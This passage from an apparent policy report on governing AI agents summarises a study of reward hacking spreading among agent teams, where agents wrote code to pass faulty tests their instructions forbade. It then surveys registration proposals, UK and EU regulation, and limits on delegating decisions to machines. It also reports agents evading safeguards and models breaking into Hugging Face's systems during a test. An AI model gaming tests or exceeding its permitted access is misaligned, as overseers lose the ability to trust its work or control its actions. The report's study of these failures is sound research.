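Approval tests and incident reports usually examine one system at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads among them. The agents received programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions prohibited.

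A regulator who tested one OpenAI model by itself would have missed most of its cheating. Only 7% of agents running the model cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when they could see a teammate's cheat that the team's shared record labelled as accepted. Among agents that saw only honest work, 4% cheated.

Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading among agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. Without a warning, one agent's cheating led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted.

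Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary office work. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

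The results are still a good reason to test agents in teams before approving them for teamwork. They also suggest that a supervisor who finds a cheat should remove it from shared records and check every agent that read it. To do that, the supervisor must be able to identify the agents.

### Hadfield's legal infrastructure

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments lack the basic institutions needed to supervise AI. Legislators debate what to require of AI companies, but officials often don't know which models exist, who is behind an agent, or how to test models and agents. Hadfield proposes three institutions to address these problems.

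The first is a national register of *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose models. Before deploying one in a country, the developer would have to disclose the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The developer would not have to meet any safety standard. Officials would keep the information confidential, as they do with tax returns, and use it to work out what further rules they needed.

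Hadfield also wants to register every agent that operates independently in markets, giving it a public, lasting identity that leads to someone who can answer a claim. Under current law, that would be a person or company. Companies already have to file an address where claimants can serve legal papers, so nobody has to track down their shareholders before suing. Similarly, if the café chain's agent failed to pay a supplier, the supplier could look up whom to sue.

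Both registers would give the authorities a way to switch a system off. Commercial buyers of a model, and businesses that deal with an agent, would have to check that its registration was valid, just as employers check that someone may legally work. This would put the burden of checking on thousands of firms instead of one agency. If officials suspended the registration, those firms would have to stop using the model or dealing with the agent.

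Hadfield's third proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a *regulatory market*. The government would set a required result, for example that driverless cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. It would license several private regulators, which would compete to work out the technical requirements and check that companies met them. Each AI company would have to choose one regulator and follow its rules. The government would supervise the regulators and revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the result.

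In American finance, a similar private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes and enforces rules for brokers under SEC supervision, but it has no competitors. Hadfield thinks competition would attract the money and talent needed to invent better tests, which governments have struggled to produce themselves.

### Evasion, privacy and lenient regulators

Some people will not register their agents. Anyone can run a published model on their own computer, and an agent that uses its owner's password looks much like its owner. Hadfield proposes relying on whoever the agent deals with to check that it is registered. This should work reasonably well with banks, pharmacies and large suppliers, which already verify their customers and could lose their licences, but less well with a website that accepts messages from anyone.

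If the tip to the Philadelphia police site had carried a registered identity, the police would have known at once that it came from Anthropic's software. But to reject every unregistered agent, the site would have to make human visitors prove who they are, and some witnesses to a murder would then stay silent. A site like this could instead ask only agents to identify themselves, which would catch honest developers' mistakes but not deliberate deception.

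Registration could also expose what people use their agents for. If the same public identifier appears whenever someone's agent books a clinic or contacts a lawyer, a data broker could build a detailed profile of that person. Hadfield promises confidentiality for the register of models, but claimants need to be able to look up agents. One compromise is to treat identifiers like number plates, which anyone can read but only people with a good reason can match to an owner's name. An agent could also show each business a different number to make its activity harder to link, and a court could trace each number to the owner.

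Private regulators raise a different worry, because AI companies would choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to attract customers with lighter rules, but replies that a regulator would lose all its customers if it lost its licence. Competing regulators would also have a reason to expose one another's failures. Hadfield concludes that industry would probably be no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones.

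The threat works only if the government can tell which regulators are lenient, and that is difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose the limit is one death per 100 million miles, and two private regulators each supervise fleets that together drive that distance in a year. The strict regulator's fleets cause 0.5 deaths a year on average, and the lenient one's cause 1.5. In any one year, the lenient regulator's fleets have a 56% chance of meeting the limit, and the strict regulator's fleets have a 9% chance of exceeding it. The government would need many years of data to judge fairly between them.

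For some of Hadfield's targets, the government would have even fewer outcomes to count. One is that an AI model should not make it easier to build a biological weapon, and nobody would want to wait for an attack to find out that a private regulator's tests were poor. The government could instead send each private regulator the same deliberately flawed system and see which ones approve it.

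## What do current rules require of general-purpose AI agents?

Hadfield's registers and private regulators are still proposals. A company that launches a general-purpose agent today must comply with laws that mostly predate such agents and were written for banks, shops, employers and software companies. Britain is a useful case because four of its regulators spent 2026 working out how existing law applies to them. The EU also has a statute on AI.

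### Four regulators and one agent

The four regulators make up the DRCF. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. In its March foresight paper, the DRCF points out that a single retail assistant could concern all four. For example, it might store a customer's purchase history, offer payment by instalments and make a misleading claim about a discount.

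The DRCF holds that agents are not exempt from any of these regimes, and that autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law. Its paper is not a statement of policy, but the regulators repeated its main point all year. The paper defines an agent as any service that can take in data, make decisions and carry out actions, whether or not it uses a language model. A special statute for agents under this definition would also cover recommendation software that companies have run for years.

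The CMA published its own guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on 9 March, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It says a business is responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, so a retailer with a turnover of £50 million could be fined up to £5 million if its agent refused refunds that customers were owed. The guidance is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026), but the consumer law it explains is.

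The comparison with an employee shows who is responsible, but it is less helpful on how carefully the business must supervise. A shop manager can train a new clerk for a week and then listen to a few calls. If the clerk takes 50 calls a day and gets 1% of answers wrong, that is one mistake every two days. An agent with the same error rate that handles 50,000 conversations a day makes 500 mistakes a day, and a manager who checked only a few conversations would miss nearly all of them.

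### What companies asked for

In April, the DRCF reported, based on what businesses had told it, that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control faster than oversight could adapt, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). This is compatible with the forum's claim in March that existing law applies, because a law can cover a product before anyone knows how to comply with it. If a man tells an agent in January to "look after my bills", it is unclear whether he has agreed to it sending his bank statements to a broker in June.

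According to the law firm Wiggin, businesses wanted duties to depend on both what a system does and how autonomous it is, and did not want regulators to divide tools into agentic and non-agentic. This approach avoids the mistake of regulating an unsupervised calculator more strictly than a supervised agent that can alter official records.

Outcome-based rules are easier for large companies to work with. A bank can pay lawyers to decide what a good outcome requires, but a sole trader who sells a bookkeeping agent might prefer a checklist. Firms told the DRCF that data protection law takes a long time to work through, and that small organisations in particular need guidance.

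In July, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA was also calling for tougher AI rules as agents spread in banking.

### From enquiries to a product launch

On 8 October, the ICO announced that ten large AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The promises include clearer explanations of how developers use personal information in training. But *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) notes that the ICO accepts some problems remain unsolved, such as how to remove a person's details from a model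 already trained on them.

The ICO also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about how they test and deploy agents, according to 商傳媒's *AI代理自主性惹議 英國監管機構要求十大開發商強化數據保護* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Earlier reports had described agents evading safeguards, using unauthorised communication channels and getting into outside systems such as Hugging Face's. Data protection law is useful here because, unlike product liability law, it clearly covers tests as well as launches if the tests involve personal data.

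The ICO gave organisations six weeks to submit evidence on how they manage these risks. Heaton, who advises small businesses, tells them that responsibility lies mostly with the business that uses an agent rather than the company that built it. This applies to a firm whose agent updates the firm's customer records, but not to a consumer product, where the developer deals directly with the public and has its own duties.

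The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for individual consumers. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) sent a joint letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers, setting out what the regulators expect of companies that bring such agents to market. In the letter, the regulators complain that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). For instance, a company might talk to the ICO about privacy without telling the FCA that its agent can make payments.

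Loosemore praises the regulators but criticises the government for not publishing a position on agents that use public services for citizens. Mistakes by these agents can be harder to put right than a shopping agent's bad choice of shop, because someone whose agent misstates their income on a benefit claim may lose the benefit and has no other provider to turn to. Loosemore worries that if ministers wait, technology companies will set the rules by default.

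Meta's UK launch of its Muse agent later in November was the first big test. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the regulator had told Meta beforehand what data protection law requires, including that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public matters because an agent that reads one person's email also reads what their friends and relatives wrote.

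Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, so the ICO can examine the product as it develops. This resembles the last stage of London and Danks's staged approval, without the earlier stages. The ICO's statement mentions no approval that Meta needed before the launch. If Meta left the scheme, the ICO could still investigate under its ordinary powers, but it would have to know what information to request.

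### When an agent needs a financial licence

Financial services are different because many activities require authorisation in advance. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) addresses banks, technology providers and social media platforms. A company may need authorisation once its agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). An agent that tells a saver about an account with a better interest rate is providing information, but if it then moves £8,000 into that account, its provider may be carrying on a regulated activity.

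Parliament decides which financial activities need authorisation from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and a company cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. Some agents will need it at launch and others later, as they gain functions. Because a single software update could make authorisation necessary, the FCA intends to keep assessing services as they change.

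The boundary between general information and personal advice is hardest to find when the agent knows a lot about its user. A magazine's recommendation to pay off credit cards before investing is general information, but the same recommendation from an agent that has read the user's bank statements looks much more like personal advice. The FCA acknowledges this difficulty and expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of financial information, backed by operational safeguards. The safeguards matter more because a disclaimer does not stop an agent from making a payment.

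This approach makes it harder for a company to avoid financial regulation by selling its agent as ordinary software. The FCA has said it will use its powers against companies that provide regulated services without authorisation. But it first has to find out what the agent does, and a general-purpose agent may do something new whenever a customer asks.

Authorised firms remain responsible for the AI they use, even if they buy it from someone else. According to Albu, they must be able to show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in normal operation and under stress. They must also follow the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support customers' financial objectives.

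The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who deal with them through agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by agents. Recognising agents would be much easier if they had to identify themselves, as Kolt and Hadfield propose.

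O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and, by the end of November, had begun to give examples of good and poor practice. The examples in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) come from supervision, talks with industry and schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's oversight.

### The EU's AI Act and uses chosen later

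The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. A model's developer has the same duties whatever task a customer uses the model for. The high-risk duties, including human oversight under Article 14, depend on what the system is for. This division works well when a company uses a model to build a single product, such as software that screens job applicants, because everyone knows the product's use in advance.

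A general-purpose agent may not have a settled use until someone gives it an instruction. The manager of the café chain might ask the same agent to find a cheaper electrician on Monday and to rank 60 applicants for a barista's job on Tuesday. Only the second task is of a kind that the Act treats as high-risk. Article 14 concerns how developers design a system, so the developer has to meet its requirements before the manager assigns that task, without knowing how the cafés will use the agent. Under Article 26, the manager would have to assign a competent, trained person to oversee the ranking, but may not realise this.

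The developer has three ways to respond. It can build the whole agent to the high-risk standard, which makes the electrician search more expensive for no benefit. It can program the agent not to rank applicants, but the agent must then detect the task even if the manager asks it to "sort these emails by who sounds most reliable". Or it can prohibit use of the agent for recruitment in its terms of service, which is by far the cheapest option but protects applicants least if the developer does nothing to enforce the ban.

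A use that changes from day to day is less of a problem under British law, because most legal duties there apply to an activity. For example, anyone who handles an applicant's personal data must follow data protection law from the moment they do so. But the law can then apply even if nobody has tested the agent for that activity.

Companies that sell the same agent in Britain and the EU have to plan for both sets of rules. The law firm Ashurst says the gap between the two is growing and will significantly affect how these companies comply.

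### An agent that buys car insurance

The DRCF warns that users may struggle to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously. Car insurance is a useful example for examining what the law requires at each step. Suppose a woman in Leeds tells a personal agent to renew her policy for no more than £600. The agent finds last year's policy in her email, requests quotes from 40 insurers and answers their questions. Half a minute after her request, it has picked a policy for £480, accepted the terms and agreed to pay monthly.

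Last year's policy listed her annual mileage as 8,000. She has since changed jobs and now drives 14,000 miles a year, but the agent copies the old figure. With the correct figure, the insurer would have charged £600.

Several UK duties apply to this purchase, and some important questions remain open:

| Step | Clear | Overlapping | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads her email | The provider must use only the personal data it needs | The ICO and, if the provider is authorised, the FCA | How much of an inbox the agent needs |
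| Compares policies | A company that arranges insurance as a business generally needs FCA authorisation | The FCA and CMA can both act on misleading rankings | How many insurers are enough |
| Answers questions | The customer must take reasonable care not to mislead the insurer | The customer, provider and insurer could each check the mileage | Which answers the agent must confirm with her |
| Accepts terms | The insurer must give her the information she needs | The insurer and an authorised provider both have to inform her | Whether sending the documents to her agent is enough |
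| Pays monthly | Arranging credit may need authorisation | The bank and insurer each decide whether to accept the agent's payment | Who bears the loss if the agent exceeds her instructions |

Overlapping duties can conflict. Data protection law discourages the provider from reading more of her email than necessary, while the Consumer Duty would require an authorised provider to avoid foreseeable harm, such as harm from an outdated mileage figure. The agent could have noticed the new job by searching her calendar and location history, but that would intrude considerably on her privacy to correct one number. It could satisfy both duties more simply by asking her how far she drives.

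The mistake becomes expensive when she makes a claim. Under the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, an insurer that would have charged more can reduce the payout if the customer was careless. It pays the same fraction of the claim as she paid of the correct premium. If a crash destroys her £10,000 car, she receives

£10,000 × (£480 ÷ £600) = £8,000

The agent has saved her £120 and cost her £2,000. She would have stayed within her budget at either price.

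The Act requires the customer to take reasonable care, and it is not obvious that she failed to. Plenty of people would trust software that had handled their bills correctly for a year. An insurer would reply that she had two weeks to read the documents and cancel. If she cannot recover the £2,000 from the insurer, she has to turn to the agent's provider. If the provider is authorised, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. Otherwise she may have to sue, and the terms of service probably disclaim liability for the mistake. Whether the provider is authorised therefore affects her chance of compensation.

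If she lived in Lyon, the data protection duties would be much the same, because Britain kept most of the EU's rules when it left. Article 14 would help her only if the agent's task counted as a high-risk use. Otherwise, it would not require anyone to let her check the mileage before the agent sent it. The new product liability rules would not cover her loss, because they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data rather than a reduced insurance payout. *SCHUFA* concerned a score that a lender used against an applicant, so it is some help if an insurer's software refuses her, but it fits poorly when an agent she appointed herself makes a bad choice.

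Some harm has no obvious culprit under either system. The DRCF points out that agents can learn to coordinate without being told to, and that a network of agents can cause harm even if each one looks harmless. If several insurers used pricing agents that all learned not to undercut one another, drivers would pay more even though no insurer had agreed anything with a rival. The CMA and the FCA both enforce competition law in financial services, so both could investigate. But that law mainly targets agreements and coordinated conduct between companies, so they might struggle to show that any insurer had broken it.

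### How much care is enough?

British regulators have largely settled who the law applies to. A company cannot avoid its duties by blaming the agent or the supplier, or by pointing to the product's label. California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously has a similar effect in lawsuits.

How much care is required is much less clear. By law, companies must avoid "foreseeable harm" and customers must take "reasonable care", and the ICO wants people to have "meaningful" control over their data. The provider of the insurance agent cannot tell from these phrases whether it must confirm the mileage, or what share of wrong answers is acceptable. The DRCF recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person for approval, but does not set them.

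In practice, the developer's default setting may determine how much supervision an agent gets. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, observes that some agents pause before every action while others complete a whole task unsupervised. Where an agent falls between the two is a design choice, and it matters whether the developer, the deployer or the user makes it. A developer that competes on convenience has a reason to choose fewer pauses.

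General wording has advantages. Regulators could apply it to agents in 2026 without waiting for Parliament, while a detailed rule from 2023 would have been about chatbots. Courts can also decide what it requires in a particular case. Suppose the insurance agent has 200,000 customers and copies an outdated mileage for 3% of them, or 6,000 people. If 5% of these make a claim during the year and each loses £2,000, together they lose £600,000. Asking every customer to confirm the mileage would take ten seconds each, or about 560 hours in total. Even at £20 an hour, that time is worth only about £11,000, far less than the expected loss, so leaving the question out would be careless under the Hand test.

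But a court would reach that conclusion only after people had lost money and somebody had sued. The calculation also gets harder as the number of questions grows. One question about mileage is clearly worthwhile, but customers who have to confirm 40 answers will probably stop reading them, as reviewers of coding agents do.

Legislators can offer more certainty by linking the duty to a recognised standard, as Texas does, but a developer may then do no more than the standard requires. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice are more flexible, because it can add to them whenever a new kind of failure appears. They would be more useful with numbers. The FCA could, for instance, expect the provider to run its agent on 1,000 simulated customers whose circumstances had changed since last year. If the agent made no mistakes, the 3/n rule would still allow for an error rate of up to 0.3% among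 such customers. If all 200,000 real customers had changed circumstances, that would be up to 600 people, and the FCA would have to decide whether that was too many.

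## Are there decisions that should never be delegated to machines?

A provider can meet a higher standard of care by running more tests and asking its customers more questions. Some people believe that no amount of care would be enough for certain decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon or send somebody to prison. They may have any of three grounds in mind:

- **Reliability.** The machine makes too many mistakes, or nobody can yet show that it doesn't.
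- **Answerability.** No person or organisation could answer for the result.
- **Duty.** One person owes the decision to another, so a machine cannot make it for them even if it reaches the right result.

Only the objection about reliability disappears as machines improve. Legislators can remove the objection about answerability by making somebody responsible, as Britain did with self-driving cars. Neither better machines nor such laws change a duty that a particular person owes. If a surgeon's mistake kills a man, the surgeon owes his widow an apology, even if software could write her a better letter.

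The reason for a ban also determines how long it should last. If legislators ban a system because it is unreliable, they should say what evidence would be enough to lift the ban. They don't need to do this if the ban is based on duty.

### The welfarist case and Eidenmüller's reply

Welfarists judge a policy only by how well off it leaves people. They would delegate a decision to a machine whenever doing so left people better off overall. If driverless cars killed far fewer people than human drivers, a consistent welfarist might eventually ban human driving. Courts already reason partly this way when they apply the Hand test.

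Horst Eidenmüller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, replied to this argument in *How Shall We Regulate Autonomous Machines?* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). He argues that welfarism ignores the categorical distinction that Western law characteristically draws between people and machines. Human rights, for example, protect people whether or not they perform well. Eidenmüller therefore sees nothing wrong with requiring driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, or with letting people drive when machines do it better. He thinks societies should even consider relaxing the standards they apply to people, because equal standards would give machines a cost advantage that might gradually shut people out of driving and other everyday activities.

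But this leniency may harm other people. A cyclist injured by a careless driver is human too, and has no obvious reason to accept a greater risk so that others can keep driving. The distinction Western law draws between people and machines also doesn't show which decisions people must keep. Eidenmüller's view is more persuasive when it protects the person the decision is about, such as a defendant awaiting sentence.

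### A sentencing system that errs less often than judges

Suppose judges in one country pass 10,000 prison sentences a year, and a panel of senior judges with unlimited time would consider 800 of them seriously wrong. By the same measure, an AI system gets only 300 wrong. If half of the judges' 500 additional mistakes are sentences that are a year too long, keeping the judges adds a total of 250 years to defendants' prison sentences every year.

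Software may already be better than judges at deciding bail, a task related to sentencing. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues ran a simulation using New York City bail decisions. It suggested that an algorithm could reduce the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% without more defendants failing to appear in court. But those bail decisions depended on predicting whether defendants would come back, and the court later found out whether the ones it released did. Sentencing has no such check, because no later event shows whether a burglar deserved three years in prison or four.

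This makes it harder to show that a sentencing system is reliable. An error is counted whenever the system disagrees with the panel, so a system trained on the panel's past sentences would score well even if the panel had always sentenced poor defendants too harshly. The system's mistakes might also be concentrated in one group. If all 300 mistakes were among the 600 defendants with foreign convictions, because the system misread their records, half of that group would receive the wrong sentence.

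If further tests removed these doubts, answerability would be fairly easy to arrange, since the justice ministry could take responsibility for the system and appeal courts could overturn its sentences. The remaining objection is that the state owes the defendant a human judge. The philosopher Antony Duff sees punishment as a way for a community to communicate blame to an offender. On that view, a program cannot communicate that blame, however accurate it is, because it belongs to no community. A welfarist would answer that an extra year in prison is a serious harm for a defendant to bear for the sake of being blamed by a human judge.

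If the right to a human judge belongs only to the defendant, the defendant should be able to waive it, much as American defendants can often waive a jury. Given these error rates, many would choose the machine. Anyone who would still forbid that choice must believe that the victim or the public also has a right to a human decision, or that a frightened defendant cannot choose freely.

A court could get some of the benefit without replacing the judge. A judge would pass sentence first, the system would flag sentences that looked too long, and a second judge would review those. The software could then never lengthen anyone's sentence. In a related ruling, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

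### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

France's data protection act of 1978 prohibits automated court decisions. According to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), it was the model for the EU's first general rule on automated decisions. The European Commission explained the EU rule in 1992 by writing that "human judgment must have its place". The current version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" of their data if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

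*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives fully automated credit scoring and recruitment as typical examples of decisions the rule covers. The café chain's coffee orders fall outside the rule because they are not decisions about a person.

Article 22 has three broad exceptions, set out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. People can then generally ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision, according to *The explanation dialogues* (2025). The consent exception makes sense if the organisation owes the person a human decision, which the person can waive. But someone who urgently needs a loan may have little choice but to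 consent.

The word "solely" creates a larger gap. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so appears to escape the prohibition. It describes the earlier EU rule as a "dead letter".

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a German consumer a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but refused to say more, citing business confidentiality. Since the bank had refused the loan, SCHUFA appeared not to have made any decision itself.

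The Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if lenders give it a "determining role" (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and without the ruling, the agency that calculated it would not have had to explain it. The ruling did not ban credit scores, because the German court still had to determine whether national law contained a valid exception.

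The same reasoning could apply to the café manager who asks an agent to rank 60 applicants. If the manager interviews the top five and never opens the other files, the ranking has in effect rejected 55 people. However, Verfassungsblog points out that a credit agency's score can count as a decision when one bank uses it and as only a factor when another does, and the agency has to inform people before it knows how the score will be used. A simpler rule would make the agency explain every score, whatever the buyer does with it. American credit law already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them.

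### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

Britain reversed the default in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most solely automated decisions, including most consumer credit predictions and predictions of reoffending, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains. Stricter rules remain for especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them state their case, have a human intervene and contest the result. An EU company needs an exception before it automates, whereas in Britain it is mostly up to the person affected to challenge the decision afterwards, which favours people with the time and confidence to complain.

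The EU may also loosen its general ban in Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments that would move away from the ban, according to AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). Member states resisted at first, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise draft appeared to remove the change. Member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own (White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

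### Delegating public power in the United States

American courts developed their own doctrine on delegation for human officials. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in 1928 that Congress can let an agency make rules only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that an agency can use algorithms without breaching the nondelegation doctrine. To use machine learning, officials have to state the goal mathematically, for example to minimise the number of dangerous factories that inspectors miss. Such a goal is more precise than most statutes. Courts also distrust delegation to private parties because those parties may act in their own interest, but an algorithm has no interests of its own. In due process cases, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk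 of error and the government's costs, so greater accuracy strengthens the case for using an algorithm.

The argument fits the systems of 2017 better than today's general-purpose agents. An official who tells an agent to "award benefits to people who qualify" has supplied no formula. The instruction might still survive a legal challenge, because the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lack of an intelligible principle since 1935. Private interests are a more serious problem, because the company that trains the agent may influence its choices. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company help run a telephone subsidy because a federal agency kept the final say. By analogy, an agency that used a company's software to decide benefit claims would need real power to overrule the software's decisions.

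Even then, the doctrine would settle only whether the agency had lawfully kept control, not whether the government owes someone about to lose disability benefits a hearing before a human.

### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. All three grounds support this position. Nobody can safely run thousands of realistic trials of a launch system, no compensation scheme could make up for a mistaken launch, and most people would say that a person must make and take responsibility for a decision to kill millions.

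However, the statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it does not define human control. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could let software interpret radar data and recommend a response.

Mistaken warnings can be as dangerous as mistaken launches. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. If one AI system had combined all the data into a single high-confidence warning, a president with a few minutes to respond would have had much less to check it against.

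### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them either. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most new weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before use. It exempts some systems, including supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases from attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

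International talks have produced less. Three months before a UN conference in Geneva, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target people. They urged governments to start negotiating a binding treaty (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

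The UN arms conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the UN's convention on conventional weapons asked a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, so a few governments could block a mandate even though campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

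*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only Russia as responsible, while *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Jurist and CNA, 2026) also names the United States. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

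Russia is right that the laws of war, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, apply whatever weapon an army uses. But most war crimes require intent or something close to it. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a wedding party for a convoy, perhaps nobody intended to attack civilians, and the state that sent the weapon may never admit responsibility. Stamp concedes that Britain's liability model for cars does not suit weapons.

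In his speech *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Pope Leo XIV said that people must never delegate certain decisions to machines. He warned that a person whose name goes onto a list of suspects or into a border-control database may be reduced to mere data. He urged states to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He also opposed legal personhood for machines because it could leave victims facing "a faceless entity" (quoted by Silverman).

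The Pope demanded "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" for decisions about life, freedom and force. This is less strict than a ban on delegation, because it would let software draw up a list of suspects if an officer properly examined each name.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, would rule out a kind of system rather than a kind of decision. They define a *fully autonomous* agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints that people have set. This is much narrower than the usual meaning of "autonomous". One level below, a developer decides which functions exist, and the agent chooses which to use and when. The café chain's purchasing agent is at this lower level, but a fully autonomous version might write a program to get round its daily spending cap.

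A review of products and research compared the benefits and risks of greater autonomy for 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Its strongest argument is that an agent free to write any code can create security breaches that no developer foresaw. When developers control the code that an agent can use, they can block dangerous actions, such as sending data to strangers.

The review collects arguments and examples but does not measure how much risk each level of autonomy adds. It finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, though it lists helpfulness and efficiency among the values that may increase with autonomy. Coding agents now write and run their own code every day, so a great deal depends on whether the constraints around them hold. Those constraints sometimes fail, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

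Supporters of more autonomous AI argue that it could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should always keep some control, even over a system with general human abilities. Most of their evidence concerns errors and security failures, which might become rarer. To justify a permanent refusal, they would need to show either that no constraint could be secure enough or that people should keep control for some other reason.

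### A ban has victims too

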